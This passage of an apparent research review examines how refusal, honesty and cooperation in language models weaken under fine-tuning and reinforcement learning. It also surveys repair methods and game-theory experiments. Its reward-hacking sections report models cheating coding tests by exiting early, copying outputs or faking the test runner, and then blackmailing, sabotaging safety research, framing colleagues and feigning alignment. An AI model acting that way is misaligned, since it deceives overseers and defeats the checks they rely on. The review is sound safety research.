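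The researchers then copied internal states from the undamaged model into the damaged one, a layer at a time, at the point where the answer begins. Copying the state after the final layer restored 96.9% of the lost preference for refusing, but it would have done so wherever the damage lay, because the model computes its first word directly from this state. Copies at earlier layers restored less. This suggests that the damage was not confined to the early layers, since a copy just after them should then have repaired it.

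A behavioral test supports the same conclusion. The researchers made damaged models begin their answers with a phrase such as "I'm sorry", without changing any weights. The harmful-response rate fell from 59.6% to 2.1% in the model trained on 10,000 extra refusals, and from 85.7% to 34.9% in one trained on only 256. The models evidently could still refuse, much as in plastic loss. But a model that has just apologized may refuse any request, harmful or not, so this test is weak evidence that it still recognizes harm.

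An experiment by Wang, Shi and colleagues strengthens that doubt. They identified 50 words and word pieces that safety training makes more probable, including "cannot" and "but", and raised their scores in a Qwen model that had only been pretrained. Harmful responses fell from 33.5% to 0.5%, while raising the scores of random words did not have this effect. Making refusal words more probable can therefore reduce harmful responses even in a model that was never taught when to refuse.

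#### Safety offset learning

Wang, Hu and colleagues study what models learn from the harmless examples. Assistants sometimes refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Training on such requests paired with helpful answers trains the model to answer where it would have refused, and it may then answer harmful requests too.

One experiment used four sets of harmless training data. The sets had the same 100 answers and differed only in the wording of the instructions, which made the original model more inclined to refuse in some sets than in others.

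| Harmless training requests that the original model refused | Harmfulness after training (1–5) |
|---|---|
| 6% | 1.07 |
| 18% | 1.62 |
| 49% | 1.72 |
| 88% | 2.03 |

Harmfulness rose with every step, although the training rewarded exactly the same answers each time. There was only one run per set, but the order is what the explanation predicts. A large initial tendency to refuse was not enough to produce this effect, however. The model started out refusing similar shares of the training requests in two cases, but it complied with only 5% of harmful requests afterwards when it could learn to disregard whatever had made the harmless requests look suspicious, compared with 69% when it could not.

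Safety offset learning falls between removing the pressure and reversing it. None of the data is harmful, but the training opposes refusal on requests that the model was wrong to refuse. This may explain why Heimann and Jacob's model became less ready to refuse both harmful and harmless requests after mathematics training. It explains the effect of training on ordinary instructions less well, because the original model refused only 2% of the requests in one set of Alpaca examples that other researchers had selected as risky, which leaves few refusals for the training to overcome.

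The researchers also compared changes in the weights, focusing on those where their specially worded data and the original data had produced the most different changes. On those weights, the changes from the specially worded data resembled the changes from harmful training more closely than the changes from the original data did, but the similarities were small. They were 0.13 compared with 0.04 for one harmful dataset and 0.23 compared with 0.20 for another, where 1 would mean the same direction.

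#### Cumulative drift

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that each harmless example moves the weights slightly toward those of a harmful model, and that these small movements add up. The researchers trained copies of a model on harmful answers and recorded the overall change in the weights, which they call a danger direction. They obtained a safety direction by training another copy to prefer safe answers. They then measured how far the weights moved along each direction during harmless fine-tuning.

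In all six combinations of three models and two instruction collections, the weights moved steadily along the danger directions and hardly at all along the safety direction, while the models became less safe. In Qwen3-8B, a safety score fell only from about 5 to 4 during most of the drift, then dropped below 1 as the drift slowed. Larger datasets led to more drift and lower safety; the final score was 3.8 after training on 3,000 examples and −0.3 after 50,000.

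The match with the danger direction may be partly due to how the researchers built that direction. They used supervised fine-tuning for the danger directions and a method based on preferences between answers for the safety direction. The harmless training was also supervised fine-tuning, so some of the movement could be common to all training of that kind. The weight comparisons in *Safety Offset Learning* suggest this, since the changes from ordinary harmless data had a similarity of 0.29 with those from one harmful dataset. A direction obtained by supervised training on safe answers would be a useful control.

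In a harder test of their explanation, Wang, Zhang and colleagues predicted which harmless examples would do damage. They scored each example by whether its update pointed more toward danger than toward safety, then trained separate models on 1,000 examples from each of five risk levels. For Qwen3-8B trained on the Dolly instructions, the harmful-response rates were 71.3%, 29.5%, 10.2%, 7.3% and 2.6%, from the highest risk level to the lowest. The scores put all five levels in the correct order in 10 of 12 such comparisons, while no rival scoring method did so in more than one of six. Scores calculated with the 8-billion-parameter model also ranked the risk correctly for a 32-billion-parameter model.

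### What would tell the explanations apart

These explanations are mostly compatible. Lost routing concerns which part of the network changes, safety offset learning concerns what the examples teach, and cumulative drift concerns how the changes add up. For example, a harmless example that trains a model to answer instead of refusing could move the weights along a danger direction, with most of the effect in the last layers. Under all three explanations, harmless data can weaken refusal without teaching the model anything harmful.

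The two explanations differ in which examples should be dangerous. If safety offset learning causes most of the damage, examples that the original model had almost no tendency to refuse should be nearly harmless. The routing experiments suggest otherwise, because training on 100 randomly chosen Alpaca instructions raised the harmful-response rate to 76.2%. However, the researchers did not report how strongly the original model tended to refuse those instructions. A future experiment could score the same examples for both refusal tendency and drift, then check which score still predicts damage when the other is held constant.

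The evidence is also mixed on how much it matters whether training examples conflict with refusal. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, choosing examples whose gradients conflict least with refusal reduced the damage in most comparisons. But under one of the paper's two ranking methods, these low-conflict examples did more damage than random ones to the model with 10,000 extra refusals (70.6% compared with 63.4%).

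Researchers could test the routing account directly by freezing the last layers during harmless training. If the account is right, most refusals should survive. If they disappear anyway, changes elsewhere in the network are enough to cause the loss, and the last layers are only where it becomes visible.

### Are the training settings to blame?

Kim and colleagues argued in 2025, in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, that aggressive training settings cause much of the loss of refusal. Large training steps can damage a model in ways that its new task does not require. On this view, the experiments reveal careless training more than a general weakness of refusal. Alssum co-wrote both this paper and the work that treats the loss as forgetting. The two explanations are compatible, since gentler training may simply cause less forgetting.

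*When Safety Routing Breaks* gives the objection considerable support. The table shows what happened to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with general knowledge measured by MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test on which guessing would score 25%.

| Training on Alpaca | Harmful-response rate | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 68.6% |
| 100 examples, all weights | 75.4% | 55.0% |
| 100 examples, LoRA | 2.4% | 68.2% |
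| 5,000 examples, all weights | 71.2% | 28.0% |
| 5,000 examples, LoRA | 44.8% | 65.3% |

When all the weights were trained, the model's general knowledge score fell by almost 14 points after 25 steps on 100 harmless examples, and the longer run left it close to chance. A developer would probably have rejected both models regardless of how they handled harmful requests. With LoRA, training on the same 100 examples did no damage.

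The last row shows that after 5,000 examples, the LoRA model had kept nearly all its general knowledge but complied with almost half of the harmful requests. The researchers conclude that LoRA delays the loss without preventing it. The length of the delay varies, since the same treatment raised a Qwen model's harmful-response rate only from 7.3% to 9.1%. Refusal can be more fragile than knowledge even in an aggressive run. Training all of Qwen's weights on 100 examples raised its harmful-response rate to 63.6% but lowered its knowledge score by less than five points.

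Seth and colleagues found large losses after a single pass with LoRA, which is not an extreme setting. Wang, Zhang and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.000005 when they tracked drift, and refusal still deteriorated, though over ten passes through the data. For their experiments on individual examples, they raised the rate tenfold to produce a stronger loss of safety. The settings clearly affect how much refusal a model loses, but many small updates can still add up to a large loss.

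*Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) derives limits on how much safety a model can keep while it gains a new capability. The limits depend on how similar the datasets are, how much their contexts overlap and how the safety loss function changes near the original weights. Some safety will be lost under any settings if the best weights for a task are far from any safe ones, but if they are close together, poor settings can cause an avoidable loss of safety.

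A fair test would tune the training settings until several runs reached the same score on the new task before comparing their refusal rates. Otherwise, a run with gentler settings may look safer because it has learned less. The result matters for the comparison with relaxed selection because, if careful training regularly preserved refusal without any safety examples, removing the pressure would not be enough to cause decay. Any loss of refusal would depend on how the model learned its next task.

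### A little continued pressure

Keeping some pressure on refusal works well and needs little data. Alssum and colleagues tested several methods from continual learning, the study of how networks can learn new tasks without forgetting old ones. Replay with dark experience (DER) mixes stored safety examples into the new training and trains the model to match the scores it originally gave each possible next word. A-GEM uses stored examples to check each update and removes the part that would weaken refusal. Learning without forgetting (LwF) keeps the model's final internal state on the new task's prompts close to what it was before the new training, without using safety examples. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalizes changes to the weights that matter most for refusal, and MagMax merges the models from before and after the new training.

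| Method | Harmful responses after mathematics | Mathematics problems solved | Harmful responses after code | Code problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% | 24.8% | 46.4% | 20.7% |
| DER | 0.5% | 22.0% | 0.5% | 18.9% |
| A-GEM | 0.9% | 22.6% | 0.4% | 20.7% |
| LwF | 2.7% | 20.4% | 4.3% | 18.9% |
| MagMax | 16.0% | 22.8% | 9.3% | 14.6% |
| EWC | 44.8% | 23.8% | 8.7% | 8.5% |

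The safety examples amounted to 5% of the new data, or 250 for mathematics and 500 for code. DER performed slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning, solving 14 fewer problems out of 500 in mathematics and three fewer out of 164 in code. The difference may be partly due to chance.

LwF is the most interesting result for the question of decay because it preserved most refusals without any safety data. It held constant the model's internal state just before word selection, which is consistent with the idea that the damage from harmless training occurs near the output. EWC, which is meant to protect important weights throughout the network, did much worse on mathematics. The comparison is suggestive at best, since each method has a strength setting and different settings might have changed the ranking.

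Even fewer safety examples may be enough. Alssum and colleagues varied the number of safety examples in runs where a tenth of the data was harmful, so the replay had to counteract training toward harmful behavior. With 250 safety examples, DER held the harmful-response rate to 2.3%, and with 50 (1% of the data), to 3.5%. Without any, the rate was 76.7%. In these runs, DER also increased refusals of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, a drawback that task scores do not show. The model refused 14.4% of these requests after DER, compared with 1.3% after ordinary fine-tuning and 3.0% after LwF.

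A developer can also apply the pressure through the choice of training data. Jung and colleagues selected examples that would help the new task without disturbing a chosen set of other behavior. In their code experiment, this produced a larger gain in programming and less drift than mixing in 10% or 20% of examples of the behavior to be preserved. The training never rewarded the old behavior, but the researchers used it to choose the examples, so some of the pressure remained. In the medical setting, the selected examples produced a gain of only 1.5 percentage points on medical questions, compared with 3.3 points for randomly chosen examples.

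Protecting a model's refusals can make it worse at the task it is learning, even when the training data is harmless. Wang, Shi and colleagues held a model's probabilities for the 50 refusal words to their original values while it learned to sort harmless news articles. With this constraint, the model gave harmful responses 6% of the time on one test, compared with 8% without it, but its accuracy at sorting news was 88.6% instead of 90.9%.

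### Repair after the damage

If refusals have disappeared, a developer can try to restore them. One method, task arithmetic, takes the difference between a model's weights before and after safety training and adds it to the damaged model. It needs no further training once that difference is available. Some other methods repeat the fine-tuning with a safeguard, and others train the damaged model not to give harmful answers. Seth and colleagues compared one method of each kind.

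| Model and task | Original refusal rate | After fine-tuning | Task arithmetic | Safeguarded repeat | Training against harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 80.3% | 77.5% | 96.7% | 93.7% | 93.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, legal | 80.3% | 51.9% | 72.8% | 93.6% | 82.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, code | 80.3% | 51.1% | 71.1% | 95.0% | 98.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, code | 78.1% | 13.6% | 68.0% | 89.0% | 99.1% |

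In most cases the repaired model refused more often than the original had. This is good news for a developer who wants refusals, but the repair added new safety training on top of whatever remained, so the result is not evidence that the old disposition had survived. The table shows methods that worked, but several other safeguards that Seth and colleagues tried hardly improved on ordinary fine-tuning.

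A repair can do harm if it is too strong. Seth and colleagues trained a small Llama model on 8,000 conversations between patients and doctors, and its refusal rate on one test of harmful requests fell from 87.0% to 57.5%. Adding a fifth of the safety difference took about three seconds and raised the rate to 72.0%, while accuracy on medical questions changed from 50.6% to 50.0%. Adding the whole difference left the model refusing only 13.5% of harmful requests and answering 20.7% of medical questions correctly. Another method, SafeMerge, which adjusts each layer according to how far it has departed from the safe model, also reached 72.0%, and accuracy on medical questions rose slightly to 53.1%.

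### Does a model relearn faster than it first learned?

A disposition that is still present but no longer expressed should return with very little training. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, after training on 100 harmless instructions, ten safety examples were enough to bring the harmful-response rate back to zero, and after 5,000 harmless instructions, 50 were enough. The original safety training had used 256 or 10,000 examples to reach zero, so relearning looks many times faster.

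The comparison is weaker than it appears from those numbers. The researchers chose 256 and 10,000 in advance and did not look for the smallest sufficient number, so ten might have been enough the first time too. The model was also a finished assistant that refused nearly all the harmful requests before the experiment began. The experiment lacks a model that never learned to refuse but was given the same harmless instructions and then the same ten examples.

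Such a control could well learn quickly. Pretraining includes a lot of text about crime, danger and people declining to help, and raising the scores of 50 words was enough to make a pretrained Qwen model stop giving harmful answers. Fast relearning might therefore mean that refusal is easy to learn, whether or not the model retains anything from its earlier safety training. Huang and colleagues found that models with more of the original safety training relearned faster, which comes closer to separating retention from ease of learning, but their finding concerns what survives when the pressure is reversed rather than removed.

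A proper test would also need harmless requests, because ten refusals could teach a model to refuse almost everything, which would also produce a harmful-response rate of zero. The restored models mostly kept their scores on tests of knowledge and reading, but one that had been trained on 10,000 extra refusals and then 5,000 harmless instructions lost more than ten points on a test of yes-or-no questions after its refusals were restored.

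## Reinforcement learning that scores only the result

In reinforcement learning on mathematics or code, a program scores the model's attempts by comparing the final number with the right answer or running tests on the code. The score depends only on the result, so the model gets no reward for being honest, declining harmful requests or accepting correction.

The effect on a cooperative disposition should depend on whether the disposition ever lowers the score. If only correct code can pass the tests, honesty doesn't affect the score, so the pressure on it is gone. If a model can also pass by tampering with the tests, honesty lowers its score on every problem it can't solve. The pressure on the coding problems is then reversed, because the score rewards dishonesty. Honesty becomes a disadvantage there, like the sticklebacks' bony plates in fresh water, and by analogy with the biology, it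 should disappear faster than if it had no effect on the score. The score still neither rewards nor penalizes conduct elsewhere, such as refusing to help a criminal.

### What the score does to a shortcut

In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) derive a result that covers both situations. They analyze training that maximizes the score minus a penalty of *β* times the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the original model. Suppose the model can approach a problem in several ways, and approach *r* earns an average score of *g*(*r*). Training that runs to its optimum multiplies the original probability of each approach by e^(*g*(*r*)/*β*), then rescales the results to add up to 1.

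If an honest approach and a shortcut earn the same score, their probabilities grow by the same factor, and the model takes the shortcut as often as before. Suppose that the shortcut always scores 1, the model originally takes it 1% of the time, and *β* is 0.1.

| Honest attempts that succeed | Use of the shortcut after training (invented example) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1% |
| 90% | 2.7% |
| 50% | 60% |
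| 20% | 97% |

The same flaw in the scoring leaves honesty almost intact on easy problems and nearly eliminates it on hard ones. A weaker penalty reduces honesty further. Cho and colleagues used a *β* of 0.001 or less in their own training, and at that strength the model would mostly use the shortcut even where honest attempts succeed 90% of the time.

The formula gives the end point of training but not the speed. RL can reward the shortcut only if the model tries it. With eight attempts per problem, a model that takes the shortcut 1% of the time would try it at least once on about 8% of problems. RL therefore involves something like the wait for a mutation, which supervised training doesn't. A strong cooperative disposition makes these attempts rarer, which partly protects it from being trained away.

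Cho and colleagues also prove that safety stays exactly the same if score and safety are statistically independent. The proof assumes that training on one request doesn't change the answers to others, so it leaves out interference between tasks, the most likely cause of the losses under supervised fine-tuning.

### When the score is indifferent

#### Why RL might forget less

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen assistant on mathematics, science questions and software tool use. They produced dozens of models with different settings, some by SFT and some by RL, and compared those that performed equally well on the new task. The RL models kept nearly all their earlier abilities, while the SFT models improved at the new task at the expense of earlier abilities. The loss was sharpest in mathematics.

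They think this happens because most tasks have many correct answers, and RL settles on the ones closest to what the model would have written anyway. Suppose a model gives a 60% probability to one correct solution, 10% to another and 30% to wrong ones. The smallest change that makes every answer correct is to remove the wrong ones and rescale, which gives 86% and 14%, at a KL divergence of 0.36 from the original. If an SFT dataset happens to contain only the less likely solution, the model has to move to 100% on that one, and the divergence is 2.3.

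In a small image-recognition network, divergence from the original model on the new task predicted forgetting almost perfectly, whichever training method was used (*R*² = 0.96). The relationship was weaker in the language models (*R*² = 0.71). A measure that weights each change by how sensitive the old task is to it predicted forgetting much less well in the small network (*R*² = 0.58). This is some evidence against Springer and colleagues' account of safety loss, which relies on a related measure, though it comes from a very different kind of network.

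The advantage comes more from training on the model's own answers than from RL itself. When Shenfeld and colleagues reinforced the model's own correct answers without penalizing wrong ones, it forgot as little as it did under full RL. When they used a method that penalized wrong answers but trained on text the model hadn't written, it forgot roughly as much as it did under SFT. In the image network, SFT on labels chosen to minimize the divergence outperformed RL.

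Rago and colleagues similarly argue that populations that change little in each new environment keep responses they aren't using. But Shenfeld and colleagues tested abilities such as common-sense reasoning, programming and general knowledge. One of their tests measured truthfulness, and none measured refusal.

#### Tests of conduct

In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained four assistants with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics and on programming, with supervised fine-tuning and with reinforcement learning. Their 15 kinds of test included refusal, truthfulness, flattery, acceptance of correction and shutdown, and power-seeking, but no games in which a player has to give something up to cooperate.

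| Results for 60 combinations of model and measure | RL | SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Average size of change | 1.53 points | 4.96 points |
| Clearly changed | 3 | 18 |
| Equivalent to the original, within 5 points | 47 | 32 |
| Unclear | 10 | 10 |

All three clear changes under RL occurred in one Llama model. It became better at resisting attempts to trick it into harmful answers and endorsed fewer stereotypes, but it invented more facts. SFT produced 28 improvements and 30 losses, which means much of the drift was not decay. Each figure averages the mathematics and programming runs, which could hide changes in opposite directions.

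The researchers also measured the distance between a model's internal states for contrasting examples, such as requests it should refuse and requests it should answer. SFT reduced several of these distances, while RL mostly preserved them. This makes it less likely that the RL models had changed in ways the behavioral tests missed.

However, the RL included a penalty for departing from the original model, which counts here as a weak maintaining pressure because it corrects departures from the old behavior. When Elcock and colleagues added a strong penalty to SFT, the average change across a larger set of measures fell from 4.68 points to 2.29, but SFT still preserved conduct less well than RL did. Shenfeld and colleagues used no explicit penalty and still found that RL caused less forgetting, which suggests that the penalty explains only part of the difference.

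Across the comparisons reported by Cho and colleagues, the harmful-response rate fell by an average of 3.2 points after RL and rose by an average of 24.75 points after SFT. These averages look even better for RL, but the RL average includes models that had only been pretrained and had little safety training to lose. The next table covers only finished assistants, tested on the largest of the five sets of harmful requests.

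| Starting model | Before | RL on mathematics | RL on code | SFT on mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 14.3% | 17.1% | 14.9% | – |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 9.9% | 15.7% | – | 27.5% and 50.3% |

On the large test set, RL raised the larger model's harmful-response rate by 5.8 points, more than sampling error would explain, but the four smaller sets showed no consistent change. The only decreases on the large set were in a mathematics model that had started at 62.6%. The two SFT models came from other research groups that used their own training data, so they differ from the RL models in more than training method. Even so, RL did much less damage than SFT, though it still harmed the assistants somewhat.

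*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compared reasoning models made by SFT, RL and distillation with matching ordinary assistants. The reasoning models often scored better on reasoning but produced more toxic text, relied more on stereotypes, leaked more private information and were worse at judging what to refuse.

#### A disposition that RL did not bring out

RL can also do worse than SFT. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained some models on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules when choosing ships for trading runs, and trained a control group on unrelated text. They then trained both groups on assignments where the charter and the profit motive favor the same ship, so following either one earned the same score. They tested the models on assignments where the two conflict.

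After SFT, a Gemma model trained on the charter followed it 34 points more often than the control did. After RL without written reasoning, the difference was 8 points, and both models usually chose profit. With written reasoning, the charter-trained model's lead over the control was moderate before RL and slightly smaller after 256 steps. In its reasoning, the model often used ideas from the charter, and sometimes quoted phrases from it, but still picked the more profitable ship.

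A likely reason is that a model finds "choose the cheapest" by trial and error more easily than a charter with seven clauses. If so, training can favor the motive that is easier to learn even when both earn the same score. But the charter was a recently taught preference about fictional ships, and may have been much weaker than an assistant's habit of refusing harmful requests.

### When shortcuts pay

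Exploiting a flaw in the scoring is called reward hacking. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied its side effects in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They took coding environments from the company's real training, told the models about ways to cheat the tests, and trained them with RL that rewarded the cheating. The models then misbehaved in settings where they could not cheat on code. They sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious users and pretended to share their trainers' aims.

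In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced the effect in Llama-3.3-70B, an openly available model from Meta. They used 103 programming problems and made the tests incorrect, so that an honest solution would normally fail. The model could pass by ending the program before the tests ran or by copying the expected outputs into its code, and the prompt hinted at both methods. In the runs where the model discovered cheating, it was cheating almost every time within 24 training steps.

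The researchers then gave the models chances to misbehave in other ways. In one scenario, the model could use blackmail to stop a company from installing a system that detects misaligned AI. In another, it worked at a trading firm and could expand its role by framing a human colleague for a compliance violation. The average of ten misconduct measures ranged from 0.25 to 0.36 in the five runs that learned to cheat. This average rose as the models learned to cheat, but did not rise in runs that never learned to.

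Jose and Stastny also trained models on a version of the problems with the loopholes closed. In principle, this isolates the effect of rewarding shortcuts, because the model and the subject matter are the same. But the control may be weak. If the repaired version kept the incorrect tests, almost no answer could earn a score, and training would have changed the model very little.

#### Why cheating on code might spread

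Training did not reward blackmail or framing a colleague. In biological terms, selection against one trait had weakened others that share its basis, as selection for taste buds may have damaged the eyes of cavefish. Here, the traits seem to be linked partly by their meaning. When the training prompt said that exploiting the tests was acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting, the models still learned to cheat, but their misconduct elsewhere stayed close to that of models that had never learned to cheat. Models trained with and without this permission learned to cheat under the same scoring, so accidental damage to shared weights does not fully explain the difference in their other behavior. The permission apparently changed what the models learned from cheating.

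Jose and Stastny tried giving permission in advance by training the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. The model then spoke favorably of reward hacking, even under hostile questioning, but after the same RL its misconduct scores were higher, between 0.37 and 0.55. Part of the increase came before RL, because the documents alone had made blackmail more common. A model's stated attitude toward a kind of conduct is therefore a poor guide to how later training will affect the model.

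#### Where the spread failed to appear

Other groups have found much less misconduct beyond reward hacking. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the Anthropic study at the UK AI Security Institute with openly available models. Their training consistently produced reward hacking, but wider misconduct appeared only in some models and runs, at average rates of about 4% to 12% in the best cases. They found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting.

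Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, found almost no wider misconduct in models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. They trained Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120b in varied coding environments without telling the models how to cheat. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before doing so, and it learned to replace the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success. The cheating carried over to some new tasks, including a chess game. On six tests of wider misconduct taken from the Anthropic study, scores stayed near zero, except that Kimi sometimes failed one of them both before and after training. The cheating did not lead to wider misconduct even when the prompt called it a sign of a broken, misaligned model, which made every cheat an act of disobedience as well.

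The two models are not immune to broad misalignment, because supervised training on bad examples caused it in both. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that a model trained on varied loopholes learns separate tricks, while a model trained on a few that always work learns that it is a cheater. They also point out that the Anthropic and UK teams used synthetic documents to teach their models about the exploits, which may tie cheating to a malicious character. The documents can't be essential, since Jose and Stastny's main runs used only hints in the prompt. But those models had also been told about the exploits, so being told may still matter.

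As predicted, then, models lose conduct faster when the scoring penalizes it. Honesty on coding problems can disappear within a few dozen steps, whereas RL with a score that didn't depend on conduct changed most measures of conduct by a point or two. For dispositions that the scoring neither rewards nor penalizes, the result depends on the model and on how it learns to cheat. A model's reasoning may give some warning of cheating. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), models training on exploitable coding tasks began to reason about the scorer before they cheated regularly, and this reasoning predicted how soon and how badly they would cheat.

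#### How little conflict is enough

The dispatcher experiments show how conflicts between a charter and profit in the training data can change a model's behavior, although this part used SFT rather than reinforcement learning. After training on assignments where the charter and profit agreed, one model followed the charter in 90% of cases where they conflicted. Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 of the 8,192 training examples, or 2%, with ones where the dispatcher chose profit over the charter. The figure fell to 13%, although the model discussed and endorsed the charter as readily as before.

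They also varied how much more the charter's choice would cost. Without the conflicting examples, the models followed the charter at about the same rate regardless of the extra cost. After training that included a few of these examples, which rewarded avoiding the extra cost, compliance fell steeply as that cost rose. If RL behaves similarly, a small share of exploitable problems in a large training set could do disproportionate damage.

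### Better starts that kept their lead

Anthropic has tested whether good conduct taught early lasts through later RL. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) prepared four versions of a small model in the Claude Haiku class. The baseline received only supervised training on general conversations and agent tasks. The other three were first trained on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave. One was then trained on the same general data as the baseline, another on high-quality conversations about harmlessness, and the third on conversations about the model's own values.

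All four versions then went through RL. Throughout, the researchers tested the models' knowledge of the constitution, their general conduct, and their behavior in scenarios that tempt a model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. The versions that started better aligned kept their lead, and alignment improved during RL even in the baseline.

However, this RL ran on environments that target harmlessness, so the score rewarded good conduct in every version and the pressure continued. This shared pressure did not erase the difference between the starting points, though it might have, since the weaker models had more room to improve. The result does not show what would happen if the rewards for harmlessness stopped.

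Kutasov and colleagues also cite the result as evidence that the blackmail seen in earlier Claude models did not come from those models' capability training. A run restricted to harmlessness can't establish that, because it includes no capability training. They are more careful about reward hacking, and say they do not believe their methods would reduce the risk in environments that encourage it.

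In a later Anthropic study, Claude devised training methods against ten kinds of misconduct, including deception and flattery. For an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, the best method used just over 2,000 examples and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72% for the released model. Anthropic notes that this study, too, did not test whether such gains persist after extensive RL on other tasks. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026), which studied only supervised training, identifies whether alignment survives capability-focused RL as an important next question.

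### The experiment that would close the gap

A direct test would start from two checkpoints that differ only in whether they received alignment training. Both would then go through a long course of RL on mathematics and code, with tests they cannot cheat and no examples or scores that concern conduct. Researchers would measure refusal, honesty and acceptance of oversight at regular intervals and calculate persistence from the difference between the two models. A second pair would train on the same problems with exploitable tests, and a third would keep some alignment training in the mix. Each condition would need several runs, with and without a penalty for departing from the original model. (Rewarding good conduct directly, as *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) does, is a different intervention.)

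OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, comes close to the first comparison. The researchers took a model about the size of o4-mini, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model, and trained one copy on 230,000 documents about AI systems behaving well and another on the same number about AI systems behaving badly. A third copy received neither set of documents. All three then received SFT and RL on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions, with no safety training.

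At the end of training, the copies still differed in the expected order on multiple-choice questions resembling the documents. In conversation, the documents showing good behavior and those showing bad behavior led to similar scores on five of seven tests, and on tests of agents the three copies did not differ significantly on average. Scores on every conversation test except blackmail rose during RL, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that unrewarded conduct always decays. But the model had only read about good behavior and had never received ordinary safety training, so it had a weaker disposition to lose. The later training also included SFT before RL, which may have removed some of the difference between the copies.

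The design of *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) is closer still. It starts with models already trained by RL to follow a constitution. Some continue with RL in Yudelson and Ivanov's exploitable environments. Others train for 50 steps on fixing software bugs, and the original tests are restored before scoring so that models gain nothing by editing them. Another group trains in the exploitable environments with questions about the constitution mixed in, and the answers make up about a quarter of the text the models generate. A matching control replaces these questions with ordinary chat requests, to separate the effect of the constitution from that of extra training.

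The bug-fixing condition has only one run per model, while most others have three, so a small loss there would be hard to distinguish from chance. Fifty steps may also be too few to show a loss. If damage grew with the fourth power of training time, as Springer and colleagues' theory predicts for harmless fine-tuning, 250 steps would do 625 times as much damage as 50.

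## Cooperation in repeated games before and after post-training

In game theory, cooperating means giving something up so that the group gains more. Language models learn from text that is full of people helping one another, and a pretrained model might pick up a tendency to cooperate from it. Post-training rewards good answers instead of the prediction of human writing, and mostly doesn't reward cooperation. The tendency might therefore weaken during post-training, which would be a case of relaxed selection.

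### How repetition makes contributing worthwhile

In one version of the public goods game, three players start with 1 point each and either keep it or put it into a pool. The pool is multiplied by 1.8 and shared equally among all three, so a player who contributes gets back only 0.6 of their own point. Keeping the point therefore earns 0.4 more whatever the others do. If the other two contribute, for example, a player ends up with 2.2 by keeping the point and 1.8 by contributing it. But the players end up with only 1 each if they all keep their points, compared with 1.8 each if they all contribute.

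Now suppose the same three players meet repeatedly, with a 99% chance of another round each time. Two of them contribute until somebody keeps a point, and then never contribute again. If the third player keeps a point, that player gains 0.4 at once but loses 0.8 in every later round. On average 99 more rounds follow, so the expected loss is about 79 points. Against such partners, contributing is the better choice whenever the chance of another round is above one third. But a group in which nobody contributes is also stable, because a player who starts contributing alone only loses points.

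Contributions in repeated play are therefore weak evidence of a cooperative disposition, since they may be self-interested.

### Seven model families at three stages of training

In *CoopShift*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) compared three checkpoints from each of seven families of openly available models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters: the pretrained model, the model after supervised fine-tuning, and the model after further training on preferences or rewards. Copies of each checkpoint played one another in seven games with 84 payoff settings, with five runs of 200 rounds per setting. The prompt stated that there was a 99% chance of another round, set long-run payoff as the goal, and included the results of up to either 2 or 40 past rounds.

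The table gives average cooperation rates with 40 rounds visible. In each cell, the first figure is for the payoffs most favorable to cooperation and the second for the least favorable.

| Game, and what counts as cooperating | Pretrained | After SFT | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods: contributing to the pool | 59.8%, 57.2% | 43.2%, 33.7% | 42.2%, 31.4% |
| Common resource: taking less | 68.0%, 65.6% | 31.4%, 27.1% | 23.6%, 19.5% |
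| Donation: paying to benefit the others | 54.3%, 54.3% | 15.9%, 13.4% | 11.7%, 8.7% |
| Volunteer's dilemma: paying for a benefit that needs only one volunteer | 80.6%, 70.2% | 51.9%, 42.3% | 46.0%, 33.8% |
| Assurance: joining a project that needs enough members | 87.2%, 87.3% | 80.8%, 75.0% | 85.2%, 76.4% |
| Traveler's dilemma: size of claim, from 0 to 100 | 39.6, 37.9 | 67.2, 67.4 | 62.6, 60.4 |

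In five of these games, the post-trained models cooperated less than the pretrained ones, and most of the drop occurred during SFT. The post-trained models also cooperated less in a seventh game, about trusting others with an investment. In the public goods and donation games, the less cooperative groups also earned fewer points, so the post-trained models were not simply better at pursuing the goal in the prompt.

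The traveler's dilemma is the exception. Two players each claim an amount, and the one who claims less gets a bonus at the other's expense. As a pair, they do best if both claim the maximum, and post-training moved the models toward that outcome.

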